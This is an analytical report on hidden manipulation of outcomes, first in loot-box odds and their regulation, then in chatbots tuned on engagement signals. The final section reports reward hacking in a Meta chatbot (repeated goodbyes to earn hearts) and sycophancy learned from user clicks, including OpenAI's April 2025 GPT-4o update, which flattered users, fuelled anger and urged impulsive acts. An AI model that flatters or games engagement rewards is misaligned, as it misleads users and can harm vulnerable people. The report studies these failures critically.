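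These answers suggest a small effect at most, but they are weak evidence. People may not remember what they spent before they saw the odds, and the survey had no comparison group of similar players who never saw them. A small number of buyers account for much of the spending on loot boxes. If the 16% included many of these buyers, disclosure might prevent a lot of harm despite a small average effect, but the survey does not establish whether they were included.

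Published odds probably have a limited effect. The buyers in Gan's model overspend because they give small probabilities too much weight, even when they know the correct odds, so publishing a 0.6% chance would not stop them from overspending.

A company can also publish true odds in a misleading form. In an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues, sellers could merge the chances of a small prize and a large one into a single figure. A rule that requires odds only for each "type" of item can allow this. Players also see other people's luckiest draws in livestreams and highlight reels, which make big wins seem more common than they are.

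Xiao and Park found no published research on whether players understand loot box odds. Many people have trouble with percentages, and children may have more. Translating the odds into money might help. If a draw costs $2 and has a 1% chance of success, a player needs 69 draws, costing $138, for an even chance of winning at least once, and 230 draws, costing $460, for a 90% chance. Graphics may also be easier to understand than numbers alone, but researchers would have to test both ideas on players.

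No company has published a randomised test of how publishing odds affects spending, though such a test would measure the effect much more reliably than a survey can. In a country with no disclosure law, a company could show the odds on the purchase screen to everyone except a randomly chosen group, then compare what the two groups spend. It could also check whether disclosure helps heavy spenders in particular.

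Governments have missed opportunities too. South Korea's statute took effect a year after it passed, which would have been enough time to require companies to hand over spending data from before and after the change.

### Why sellers gain by misstating the odds

Suppose a box costs $2, the company states a 2% chance of the prize, and buyers want nothing else in the box. Anyone who values the prize at $100 or more will buy, since 2% of $100 is $2. If the stated odds are true, a buyer who keeps going until she wins spends $100 on average. If the real chance is 1%, she spends $200 on average, so the company doubles its revenue from her without changing the price. If she values the prize at $150, she loses $50 on average when she expected to gain $50.

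A company that honestly disclosed a 1% chance would lose every buyer who values the prize at less than $200. A company that advertises 2% but sets the chance at 1% attracts as many buyers as real 2% odds would, while charging them an average of $200 per prize.

Chen, Elmachtoub, Hamilton and Lei reached a similar conclusion in their study of loot box pricing and design. In their model, an honest seller offering many items earns close to the maximum by making them all equally likely. A seller who deliberately misstates the odds can earn significantly more, so the researchers argue that loot boxes need strict regulation. Elmachtoub and Lei also worked on the 2022 study of matchmaking.

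Disclosure alone does not remove this incentive and may even strengthen it, because buyers who might assume the worst when they see no odds are more likely to trust a precise figure that the law requires. An individual buyer is also unlikely to make enough draws to detect a false one. But a false figure, like Nexon's false announcement in 2011, is much easier to prosecute than silence.

Whether lying about odds is profitable depends on the chance of being caught and the consequences. If a false figure would bring in 1 billion won and the maximum penalty is 20 million won, lying is profitable even if the company is certain to be caught. Under South Korea's statute, the company avoids even that penalty if it corrects the figure when ordered. The threat of a larger fine for deception, or of a boycott, could deter the company, but only if someone can obtain the records that prove the odds were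 false.

Personalised odds can raise revenue even if the company tells each buyer their true odds. Suppose one buyer values the prize at $100 and another at $400. The box still costs $2, and both keep buying until they win.

| | Chance for the $100 buyer | Chance for the $400 buyer | Average spending by each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same odds for both | 2% | 2% | $100 and $100 | $200 |
| Personalised odds | 2% | 0.5% | $100 and $400 | $500 |

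The buyer who values the prize at $400 will accept a 0.5% chance, since 0.5% of $400 is $2. Her worse odds act as a higher price. If the company published the 0.8% average across all draws, the other buyer would leave. The company does best by showing each buyer her own odds, and an auditor would find both figures correct. A regulator could prevent this only by requiring odds to be equal for everyone as well as accurate.

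Companies can only estimate how much a player values a prize, though past spending is a good clue. Some have patented systems that would use purchase history to lower the chance of a rare item for players likely to keep spending. There is no public proof that any game has used one.

### What the rules do not reach

Odds disclosure rules apply to paid draws for items. Even in these draws, a company may be free to give players different odds, unless the rule requires it to state each buyer's own odds or treat everyone alike. A pity rule can also make the published figure unclear, because a player who has lost 80 draws in a row may have a much better chance than one who has just won.

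The rules also leave out dynamic difficulty adjustment. When Electronic Arts secretly made a puzzle level easier or harder, the player was not buying a random item. Nor would she be if she paid for an extra life and the software then gave her a difficult board. The company's hidden choice would partly determine the result she paid for, but the purchase screen would show no odds.

Matchmaking falls outside the rules for the same reason. A player who buys packs in a football game may know the exact chance of drawing a particular striker, but not that the software has picked a stronger opponent for his next match. The odds of winning a match are harder to publish than the odds of a loot box because they depend on both players' skill. Companies could still publish them, since engagement-optimised matchmaking already estimates them.

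## Penalties, bans and new proposals for games, 2024 to 2026

Requiring companies to publish their odds does little good if nobody checks the figures or if lying is profitable. South Korea has worked on both problems since 2024. Other governments have restricted sales to children, and the European Commission has proposed a general ban on manipulative design.

### False odds in South Korea

After fining Nexon over *MapleStory*, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) penalised Gravity, Wemade, Krafton and Com2uS in 2025 for giving players wrong odds. Krafton, which publishes the shooting game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, had listed small chances of getting some items that players could not get at all. The four companies had already corrected the figures and compensated players, and each had to pay only 2.5 million won (about $1,800).

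Late that year the KFTC fined another publisher, Webzen, 158 million won (about $108,000) over *MU Archangel*. Webzen had not told buyers that some of the game's rare prizes could not appear until a player had made a certain number of draws, which is the reverse of a pity rule. If a prize has a stated chance of 1% but cannot appear in the first 100 draws, a player who keeps going until she wins needs 200 draws on average instead of 100. A player who stops after 100 draws has no chance of winning, although the stated odds imply a 63.4% chance. An auditor who looked only at later draws would find the published 1% correct.

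Since August 2025, South Korean law has also made it easier for players to sue. A company that publishes false odds, or none, must compensate players for their losses unless it proves that it was neither dishonest nor careless. If it acted deliberately, a court can award up to three times the loss. Putting the burden of proof on the company makes sense because it holds the records of who changed the odds and why.

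Players must still show that they lost money, and courts find that loss hard to measure. Kim Junsung, who sued Nexon over Cubes, recovered about 570,000 of the 11 million won he had spent. Tripling that amount would have given him about 1.7 million won, which is hardly worth years in court. Companies face a larger threat when many players claim at once. Three times what Nexon agreed to pay about 800,000 *MapleStory* players would be 65.7 billion won, more than five times its fine.

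The government has also tried to make foreign publishers comply, as some had ignored its orders. Since October 2025, large foreign publishers have had to appoint a representative in the country.

Some companies now offer refunds before a regulator orders them. In January 2026 Nexon offered to refund all purchases in a newer mobile game, *MapleStory: Idle RPG*. In the weeks after launch, players who paid to redraw their characters' abilities could not get the highest values the game listed, and staff had fixed the error without announcing it. Having to refund every purchase gives a company a much stronger reason to test its odds than a penalty of 2.5 million won.

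### The Genshin Impact settlement and New York's lawsuit

The United States has no federal law on loot boxes, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer protection agency, used general consumer law and a children's privacy law against Cognosphere, the publisher of *Genshin Impact*. In January 2025 the FTC alleged that the company had misled players, including children, about their odds of winning the rarest prizes and how much those prizes would cost. It also objected that the game's several virtual currencies made the price of a draw hard to work out. Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million but said that many of the allegations were inaccurate, and no court ruled on them.

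The game's published odds can give a buyer the wrong idea of the cost. The 0.6% chance and the guarantee after 90 draws apply to top-rank prizes as a group. When the game features a new character, a player's first top-rank prize may be a different one, but the next is then certain to be the new character. Getting that character can therefore take up to 180 draws, or about $360 at $2 each.

Under the settlement, Cognosphere may not sell loot boxes to anyone under 16 without a parent's consent, and it may not misstate odds or prices. It must publish its odds and the exchange rates between its currencies, and must let players buy loot boxes directly with real money. These terms bind only Cognosphere, but other companies can see from them what the FTC may ask for. The payment was small, equal to about two and a half days of the game's average revenue in its first year, when it took in $3 billion.

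In February 2026, New York's attorney general sued Valve, the publisher of *Counter-Strike 2*, alleging that its loot boxes are illegal gambling. Players can resell the items they win, sometimes for large sums, so the prizes have a cash value that prizes in most other games lack. If New York wins on this theory, Valve could not defend its loot boxes by showing that the odds were accurate and the same for every player.

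### Brazil's ban and Europe's new age ratings

Brazil's Law 15.211, in force since March 2026, bans loot boxes in games that are aimed at children and teenagers or likely to attract them. The maximum fine is 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation. Belgium's experience suggests that the ban's effect will depend on whether officials check games and punish violators. Publishers can also comply by keeping minors out of a game, which would leave it unchanged for adults.

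Europe's games industry made a milder change through its Pan-European Game Information (PEGI) age ratings. Since June 2026, any game with paid random items has been rated at least 16, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026). This moved *EA Sports FC*, the successor to the *FIFA* series, up from PEGI 3.

The new rating gives publishers that want to sell to families a reason to drop loot boxes. It also helps parents who use a console's settings to block games above a certain age. But the rating depends only on whether a game sells random items, so a publisher that states its odds accurately gets no better rating than one that lies about them.

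### What the Digital Fairness Act would do

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, published on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100, is a proposal to rewrite the EU's main law on unfair selling. The current law is a 2005 directive that prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices. Each member state had to turn it into national law, which led to 27 versions. The proposal keeps the directive's substance but makes it a regulation, which applies directly throughout the EU, and adds rules for digital products.

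EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that enforcement is the main reason for the change. The Commission wants to investigate some large cross-border cases itself, and it can enforce only provisions that apply directly.

Article 10 would prohibit companies from designing or running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Article 10 would apply to any company that deals with consumers through an online interface. An annex lists designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law.

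The rules for games are stricter if a game is directed at minors or if the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that a player is under 18.

| | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Loot boxes and other "paid-for variable reward systems" | Allowed, with published odds and an off switch | Banned |
| Paying to win or to progress | Allowed | Banned |
| Paid virtual currency | Allowed | Off until a parent approves |
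| Items priced in virtual currency | Must show their value in real money | Must show their value in real money |

The off switch could help the buyers in Gan's model who believe each draw will be their last. They could turn off loot boxes when calm and not have to resist them later. The switch would help much less if they could turn loot boxes back on immediately. Evans (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes*, reports that the draft would also require spending limits.

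Accounts of the odds rule differ on how specific the published odds must be. Petrov writes that games would have to show which types of item can appear and the odds of each type. Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes, virtual currencies* (2026), which describes a draft leaked the day before publication, refers to the probability of getting each item. If odds by type are enough, a company could publish one figure for a whole group of prizes. Apple's rule allows this, but South Korea's statute does not.

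The ban on paying to progress includes paid ways past artificial difficulty barriers. It would probably stop a company from charging a child to pass a gate like the one in the trial by Ascarza and colleagues, where players otherwise had to wait five days. It is less clear whether the ban covers selling an extra life on a hard level, because designers choose the difficulty of every level and a hard one may simply be more fun. Internal records could settle such cases, for example by showing that the company made a level harder after noticing that players bought more help there.

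### Fines and the time they would take to arrive

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. When national authorities act together in a cross-border case, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if they cannot establish that turnover. For a publisher with a worldwide annual turnover of €2 billion, including €300 million from the countries where it broke the rules, the Commission's maximum would be €120 million and a national maximum set at 4% would be €12 million.

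These sums are far larger than the 20 million won that a company risks under South Korea's disclosure statute, but they could still be smaller than the gain from deceiving players. If false odds raise a company's sales by 2% of its turnover each year, the extra revenue passes the 6% maximum after three years. Nexon's concealment lasted more than ten years, so even a high maximum may not deter a long deception unless someone discovers it early.

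Another provision would make cases easier to prove by automatically treating any breach of the new digital rules as unfair. A regulator that found missing odds would not have to show that the omission changed what people bought. Nexon has argued that there was no evidence its customers were misled, but that defence would be of little use against such a charge.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each amend the proposal, and they must agree on a final text. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. They would also cover companies outside the EU that sell to players inside it.

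### Whether the act covers secretly adaptive odds and difficulty

The rules for games mostly concern what companies may sell and what they must show buyers. The act's general provisions, which no court has interpreted, would largely determine whether a company could still secretly change a player's results.

A company most clearly breaks the duty to show the odds when it publishes odds of 1% and then secretly lowers them to 0.5%, because the published figure is then false. It probably also misleads buyers under the part of the old directive that the act keeps.

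Odds that differ between players are harder to classify. A company that shows everyone an average of 1% while giving loyal customers 0.5% misleads those customers. If it shows each buyer the correct personal odds, however, it may fall outside Article 13, which restricts personalised prices only if they are likely to cause harm and the company knows that the buyer is a minor or vulnerable. A company that charges everyone €2 could also argue that it has not personalised the price, even though worse odds effectively raise it. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists price personalisation among the subjects on which it is not yet clear whether the proposal protects consumers well.

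Hidden changes to difficulty are the least certain case, because a player may not be buying anything when the software picks an easier or harder board. A regulator would have to rely on Article 10 and answer two objections.

The company might argue that a puzzle's starting layout is not part of an "interface", a word that suggests menus and buttons. The Digital Services Act defines "online interface" to include any software, such as a mobile app. If the new act uses the same definition, this objection is weak.

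The company's better argument is that it deceived nobody, because it never promised that all players would get the same boards. But Article 10 also covers designs that distort economic behaviour without deceiving anyone. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the old directive treated a decision to keep using a service as an economic one, and the proposal is meant to make that guidance binding. Randomised tests could then provide evidence of distortion. In the trial by Ascarza and colleagues, players who secretly received easier boards made about 20% more real-money purchases on the first day. A regulator could reasonably call that a material effect, but would still have to explain why helping players to win distorted their behaviour rather than simply improving the game.

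The Commission could remove much of this doubt by listing undisclosed changes to a player's odds or difficulty among the designs that are always unfair. Companies might challenge the addition in court, because EU treaties let the Commission supplement a law only on non-essential points. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether new prohibitions count as non-essential. It would be safer for Parliament and the Council to add the practice to the list themselves.

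Matchmaking raises much the same questions. If a company advertises matches between players of similar skill but secretly arranges losses to keep other people playing, it has made a false claim about its product, which the existing directive prohibits. A company that says nothing about how it picks opponents is in a stronger legal position.

### Objections from the industry

Two trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate". In a joint statement quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026), they said the act would leave Europeans with fewer games and undermine protections that already work, such as age ratings, parental controls and spending tools.

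Their most specific complaint is that the act would treat every game rated below PEGI 18 as directed at children. A rating indicates whom a game is suitable for, not who plays it or whom the publisher wants to attract. A slow railway simulation might suit a seven-year-old and have almost no players under 40.

Under the draft, a rating would count only as evidence, along with account data and marketing, so the complaint overstates its effect. The leaked version also treated minors as a significant part of a game's audience if they made up at least 25% of it. The railway game's publisher could counter the rating with its own figures, but a cautious company facing a fine of 6% of turnover might not want to rely on that argument.

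The new PEGI rule makes the problem worse, as Petrov points out. A game that sells loot boxes is rated at least 16, and if that rating shows that the game is aimed at minors, the act bans the loot boxes. A publisher that wanted to keep them would need a rating of 18, even for a football game, and still could not sell them to any player it knew to be under 18. Germany's trade body also objects that a 17-year-old would face the same bans as a six-year-old. Legislators could meet the first objection by requiring evidence of who plays a game. Their answer to the second depends on how much freedom they want to give older teenagers, and the industry has a reasonable case for treating them differently from younger children.

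Companies also say the rules are vague. Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that trade bodies fear the ban on paying to progress could cover almost any purchase that speeds up progress. It adds that small studios would have to pay for legal reviews even if they avoid aggressive sales methods. Petrov lists further gaps that other outlets found. The text does not explain how a game with both adult and teenage players should handle purchases needed to progress. It is also unclear whether switching off a virtual currency would stop a child from spending coins already in the account.

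The objection to showing prices in euros is weaker. Ilkka Paananen, the chief executive of the Finnish games company Supercell, argues in Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026) that players buy currency at different prices, so "any euro figure is a guess". The draft deals with this by ignoring bulk bonuses and promotions. If 1,000 coins normally cost €10 and a player buys 2,500 for €20, a 1,000-coin item would be shown as €10, although she effectively paid €8 for it. That figure is too high, but it is still more useful to her than a price in coins and is unlikely to make her overspend.

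Paananen also says that about 95% of Supercell's monthly players pay nothing, and that there will be fewer free games if companies earn less from the rest. This is a real drawback, since paying players fund the game for everyone else. Its size depends on who is paying. The company would lose little from adults who keep buying when they know the odds and the price in euros. It would lose a lot only if much of its revenue comes from minors, or from adults who would stop buying if they had clear information or an off switch. Such a loss would be partly a sign that the rules were needed.

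King, the maker of *Candy Crush*, shares Supercell's concerns. In September 2026, a network of EU consumer authorities targeted both companies, among others, over how they sell in-game currencies, so they already face pressure under existing law.

Scottish Games Network attributes the proposal to a few aggressive companies whose methods have damaged the reputation of honest studios. The evidence on loot boxes suggests a wider problem, since Xiao and Lund found that fewer than one in ten of Britain's high-grossing games with loot boxes followed the industry's own principle on publishing odds.

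### What consumer groups wanted

BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, welcomed the act as a way to give people back control over the time and money they spend online, but it had asked for more. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published in March, called for a complete ban on paid loot boxes, pay-to-win purchases and premium virtual currencies. BEUC also wanted the law to confirm that buyers can cancel any in-app purchase within 14 days without giving a reason.

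The Commission's proposal is closer to what Spain requested. According to Agence Europe's *Spain wants “clear safeguards” for minors in future Digital Fairness Act*, the Spanish government asked in a June paper for limits on loot boxes and pay-to-win purchases to protect minors.

BEUC and the Commission disagree partly about whether information is enough to protect adults. The Chinese survey gives BEUC some support, since most buyers said that seeing the odds had not changed their spending. But a complete ban would also stop adults who understand the odds, can afford the draws and enjoy them. The Commission's off switch leaves that choice to each player. A long withdrawal period would be especially awkward for random draws, because buyers could cancel all their losing draws and keep the winning ones.

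### Britain's four-point plan

The United Kingdom has kept relying on the industry's own loot box principles to protect children. On 4 December 2026, its government published research which found that these protections had not been fully effective. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had commissioned the work in 2024, and the researchers surveyed more than 2,300 parents and nearly 2,500 children.

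Parental controls were widely available, and most parents knew about them. But a third of parents lacked a basic understanding of loot boxes, and few knew about their risks. These parents could set a spending limit on a console and still not realise that a purchase they approve is a random draw. The finding that 45% of children had spent money on loot boxes does not show how many did so without permission, or how much they spent.

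The British government now wants to keep children from accessing loot boxes without a parent's informed permission. Its plan asks companies for better age checks, greater awareness of the risks, clearer information, and monitoring and reporting. Ukie, the country's games trade body, agreed to lead the work. The announcement sets no deadline, and no penalty for companies that don't take part.

The monitoring could be the most useful part, given how little enforcement the earlier principles had. Regular reports would help if they named specific games and someone independent of the publishers checked them. They would help more if companies had to compare the published odds with records of actual draws, since parents cannot give informed permission when the stated odds are wrong.

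Britain is also unlikely to use its gambling law. In 2022 the previous government concluded that loot boxes do not meet the legal definition of gambling. It accepted that people who buy them are more likely to suffer gambling-related harm, but said nobody had established that loot boxes cause the harm. People who already gamble heavily may simply be more attracted to loot boxes.

British players may still get some of the EU's protections. Publishers may not want to maintain a separate European version of each game, and Scottish Games Network expects the large online stores to apply the strictest rules worldwide. China's disclosure law may already have had a similar effect in Britain. Ukie has urged the British government not to follow the EU, arguing that blanket restrictions take decisions away from parents.

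## Chatbots tuned on engagement signals, 2023 to 2025

Companies can secretly change the wins, losses and prizes in a game, or the replies in a conversation with a chatbot. A language model gives each possible reply a probability, and training it on engagement signals changes those probabilities. If flattered users come back more often, this training can make flattery more common.

To tune a chatbot on engagement signals, a company logs conversations and labels each reply by what the user did next, such as clicking thumbs-up, sending another message or returning the next day. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict that label from the conversation and the reply. It then uses the predictions either to pick the highest-scoring of several draft replies or to train the chatbot to produce more replies that score well.

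### How Chai Research picked replies in 2023

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In 2023, when the app had millions of daily users, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues argued in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that a social chatbot should above all be engaging and entertaining. They noted that companies often want to maximise retention, but that retention takes weeks to measure. They therefore looked for signals that appear within a conversation.

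The researchers' chatbot was GPT-J, a freely available language model that they had trained further on novels, because ordinary conversational data made it bland. They also had 50 million logged conversation excerpts, each ending with a chatbot's reply. The simplest labelling counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message and as unengaging if the conversation ended there. Another counted a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to regenerate it. They trained a reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest.

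Picking replies this way can make an occasional behavior common. Suppose one in five of a chatbot's draft replies to "good night" pleads with the user to stay, and the reward model scores those drafts highest. With four drafts, the user sees a plea 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time. With 16 drafts, which Chai also tried, it would be 97%.

Chai tested its reward models on live users, some of whom used the chatbot without a reward model. In the published tables, the best reward model made conversations about 51% longer, though the abstract gives a gain of "up to 70%". The paper was an unfinished draft, with an "X" in place of some numbers, so its figures deserve some caution. A separate test followed new users for 30 days.

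| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users without a reward model were still active on day 30, a 30.3% gain would raise that to about 13%.

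The signal that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. People usually regenerate a reply because they dislike it, so much of the gain in retention may have come from better replies. A rise in retention therefore doesn't prove manipulation. But Chai's tests measured only how much people used and liked the product, and a chatbot that made its users dependent could have produced the same results.

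### Training with a penalty for drift

Drafting several replies to every message is expensive and can be slow. Irvine and colleagues found that one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. A company can avoid the extra drafts by training the chatbot itself, usually to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

- *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is the chatbot's reply, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for that reply.
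- E means the average over many conversations and over the replies that the chatbot, π, now tends to give. The first term is thus the expected reward.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot has drifted from the original model, π₀. It is the average of log(π(*y*|*x*) ÷ π₀(*y*|*x*)) over the chatbot's replies. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the chatbot favours replies that the original model rarely gave.
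- β sets the price of drift. A company needs some penalty because the reward model learned from ordinary replies, and its predictions become unreliable for strange ones.

The reward often combines several aims. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a user would react with a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot. In all three, the reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in one version, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third.

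With the same weights, a small engagement signal can outweigh accuracy. Suppose a user asks whether she has saved enough to retire at 60. Reply A is cautious. Reply B is more reassuring and slightly less likely to be correct, but the reward model predicts that it will bring her back more often. The replies are equally safe, so safety does not affect the comparison.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
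| Chance of being correct (weight 0.7) | 95% | 92% |
| Predicted chance that she returns tomorrow | 40% | 50% |
| Reward with no weight on returning | 0.665 | 0.644 |
| Reward with a weight of 0.1 on returning | 0.705 | 0.694 |
| Reward with a weight of 0.3 on returning | 0.785 | 0.794 |

Reply B scores higher than reply A once the weight on returning exceeds 0.21. Even when that weight is 0.3, accuracy counts for more than twice as much as returning. The user cannot see this happen, because she receives only reply B, which is friendly and probably right, and cannot compare it with reply A.

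The penalty for drift determines how often the chatbot will give reply B. Suppose the original model gave it 20% of the time. At a weight of 0.3, always giving B would raise the expected reward by 0.8 × 0.009 = 0.0072. If β is 0.01, the penalty would be 0.0161, which is more than the gain, and the best policy gives B only 38% of the time. If β is 0.002, the best policy gives B 96% of the time. The penalty limits how much the chatbot changes, whether the changes are good or bad.

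Meta's experiment was more complex than this example because it applied each reward to a separate set of conversations, but it found a similar trade-off. In a live test, the version that gave the signal a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version without the signal, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a weight of 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users put a heart on only about one reply in 1,000, so the larger gain amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness scores came from a reward model, so they don't show exactly how much worse the answers were.

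Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. This correlation does not prove that getting people to give more hearts makes them return, because someone who already likes the chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

The training also made the chatbot say goodbye more often, which nobody wanted. Users often send a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In the version with the highest weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The goodbyes probably shortened conversations, which a company tuning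 for engagement would want to avoid.

Other side effects would be harder to spot. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it gave proper refusals low scores because users rarely reward them. The gain in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues read samples and ran software that rates tone, which showed that the chatbot had become more cheerful, but they wrote that these methods could miss subtler changes. A company can therefore train a chatbot on its users' reactions without fully knowing how that changes its behavior.

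### Releasing the version that keeps more users

A company can tune a chatbot for engagement without including user behaviour in the training reward. It can train several versions, give each to a random group of users, and release the one with the highest retention. If some versions happen to flatter users more, and flattery brings users back, the company will tend to release a more flattering version, and these small differences can add up over many rounds.

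Meta combined this method with training for the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, including eight developed after the public launch in July 2024. Meta tested each of these eight for seven days against the version then in use. Seven increased both how regularly people used the characters, by up to 8.8%, and the amount of use per user, by up to 19.4%. Electronic Arts had similarly tuned a puzzle game to increase the number of rounds played, but it could change only the starting boards, while Meta could change anything the characters wrote.

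Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Meta also predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes or click thumbs-up, and used these predictions to help choose training examples. Nie and colleagues advise against using such predictions directly as the reward. They found that people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a chatbot trained on those clicks learns to flatter.

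Meta also found that a reward model can mispredict what people like. The model rated version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high share, but people who used version 12 used it 2.9% less. Meta later tried to keep this share below 65%. A live test is good at catching a chatbot that exploits errors in the reward model, because users lose interest, but it will not catch one that keeps people talking by manipulating them.

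The penalty for drift also offers limited protection here, because Meta compared each new model with a running average of the starting model and later ones, and that average moved as the model changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used both methods in an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. It told one user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

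OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

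Testing each change separately can miss this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 lower than an honest one, and each of three changes adds 0.2 to the flattering reply's score. The honest reply still scores 0.3 higher with any one change, but the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher with all three.

OpenAI had also tested the combined update, but none of its pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. The results of its standard tests were good, as were those of a trial with a small number of users, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two replies people preferred, and "usage patterns". The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because it partly measured the same thing. If a model has learned to flatter people into clicking thumbs-up, more clicks in a trial are no evidence that it is better. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off,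 but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI did not specify which usage patterns it had examined. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, supplies some of the missing details. Four employees said that users in the trial preferred the replies of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial results.

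By then, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside OpenAI. The employees' account fits the company's description of its trials, so it is credible that return visits helped HH win. They may not have been decisive, because users also preferred HH's replies when asked. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted a sycophantic chatbot, but hidden outcome manipulation does not require intent. OpenAI had changed the replies people got in a way that raised its usage figures, without announcing the update beforehand or telling users about the new reward signal.

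OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described the restored version, called GG and first released in late March, as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries it was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose the gains in maths, science and coding. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating.

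Public complaints led OpenAI to remove the blatant flattery within days, but a milder form remained. The milder form may have done more harm, since people are less likely to discount praise that sounds plausible. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises a less agreeable chatbot would have prevented.

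OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. The first promise matters most, because it would let the people who objected to HH block a release despite good usage figures. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

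OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to "long-term user satisfaction", which could help or hurt depending on how it measures satisfaction. If it asks people a month later whether the advice was good, a flattering answer that led to a bad decision should score poorly. Counting how many of them still use ChatGPT would measure engagement again, over a longer period.

### What companies say about engagement

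In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by "time spent or clicks" and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It said it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

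The distinction between time spent and return visits is reasonable, but return visits still give OpenAI an engagement signal. Someone who switches from using ChatGPT for 40 minutes every Sunday to using it for five minutes a day spends less time on it, 35 minutes a week, but returns seven times as often. ChatGPT may have become more useful to her, or she may now check every small decision with it, and the number of visits would be the same in both cases.

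Some evidence links heavy chatbot use to worse outcomes. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because unhappy or lonely people use chatbots more, but the finding is still a reason not to treat frequent use as proof that a chatbot is helping.

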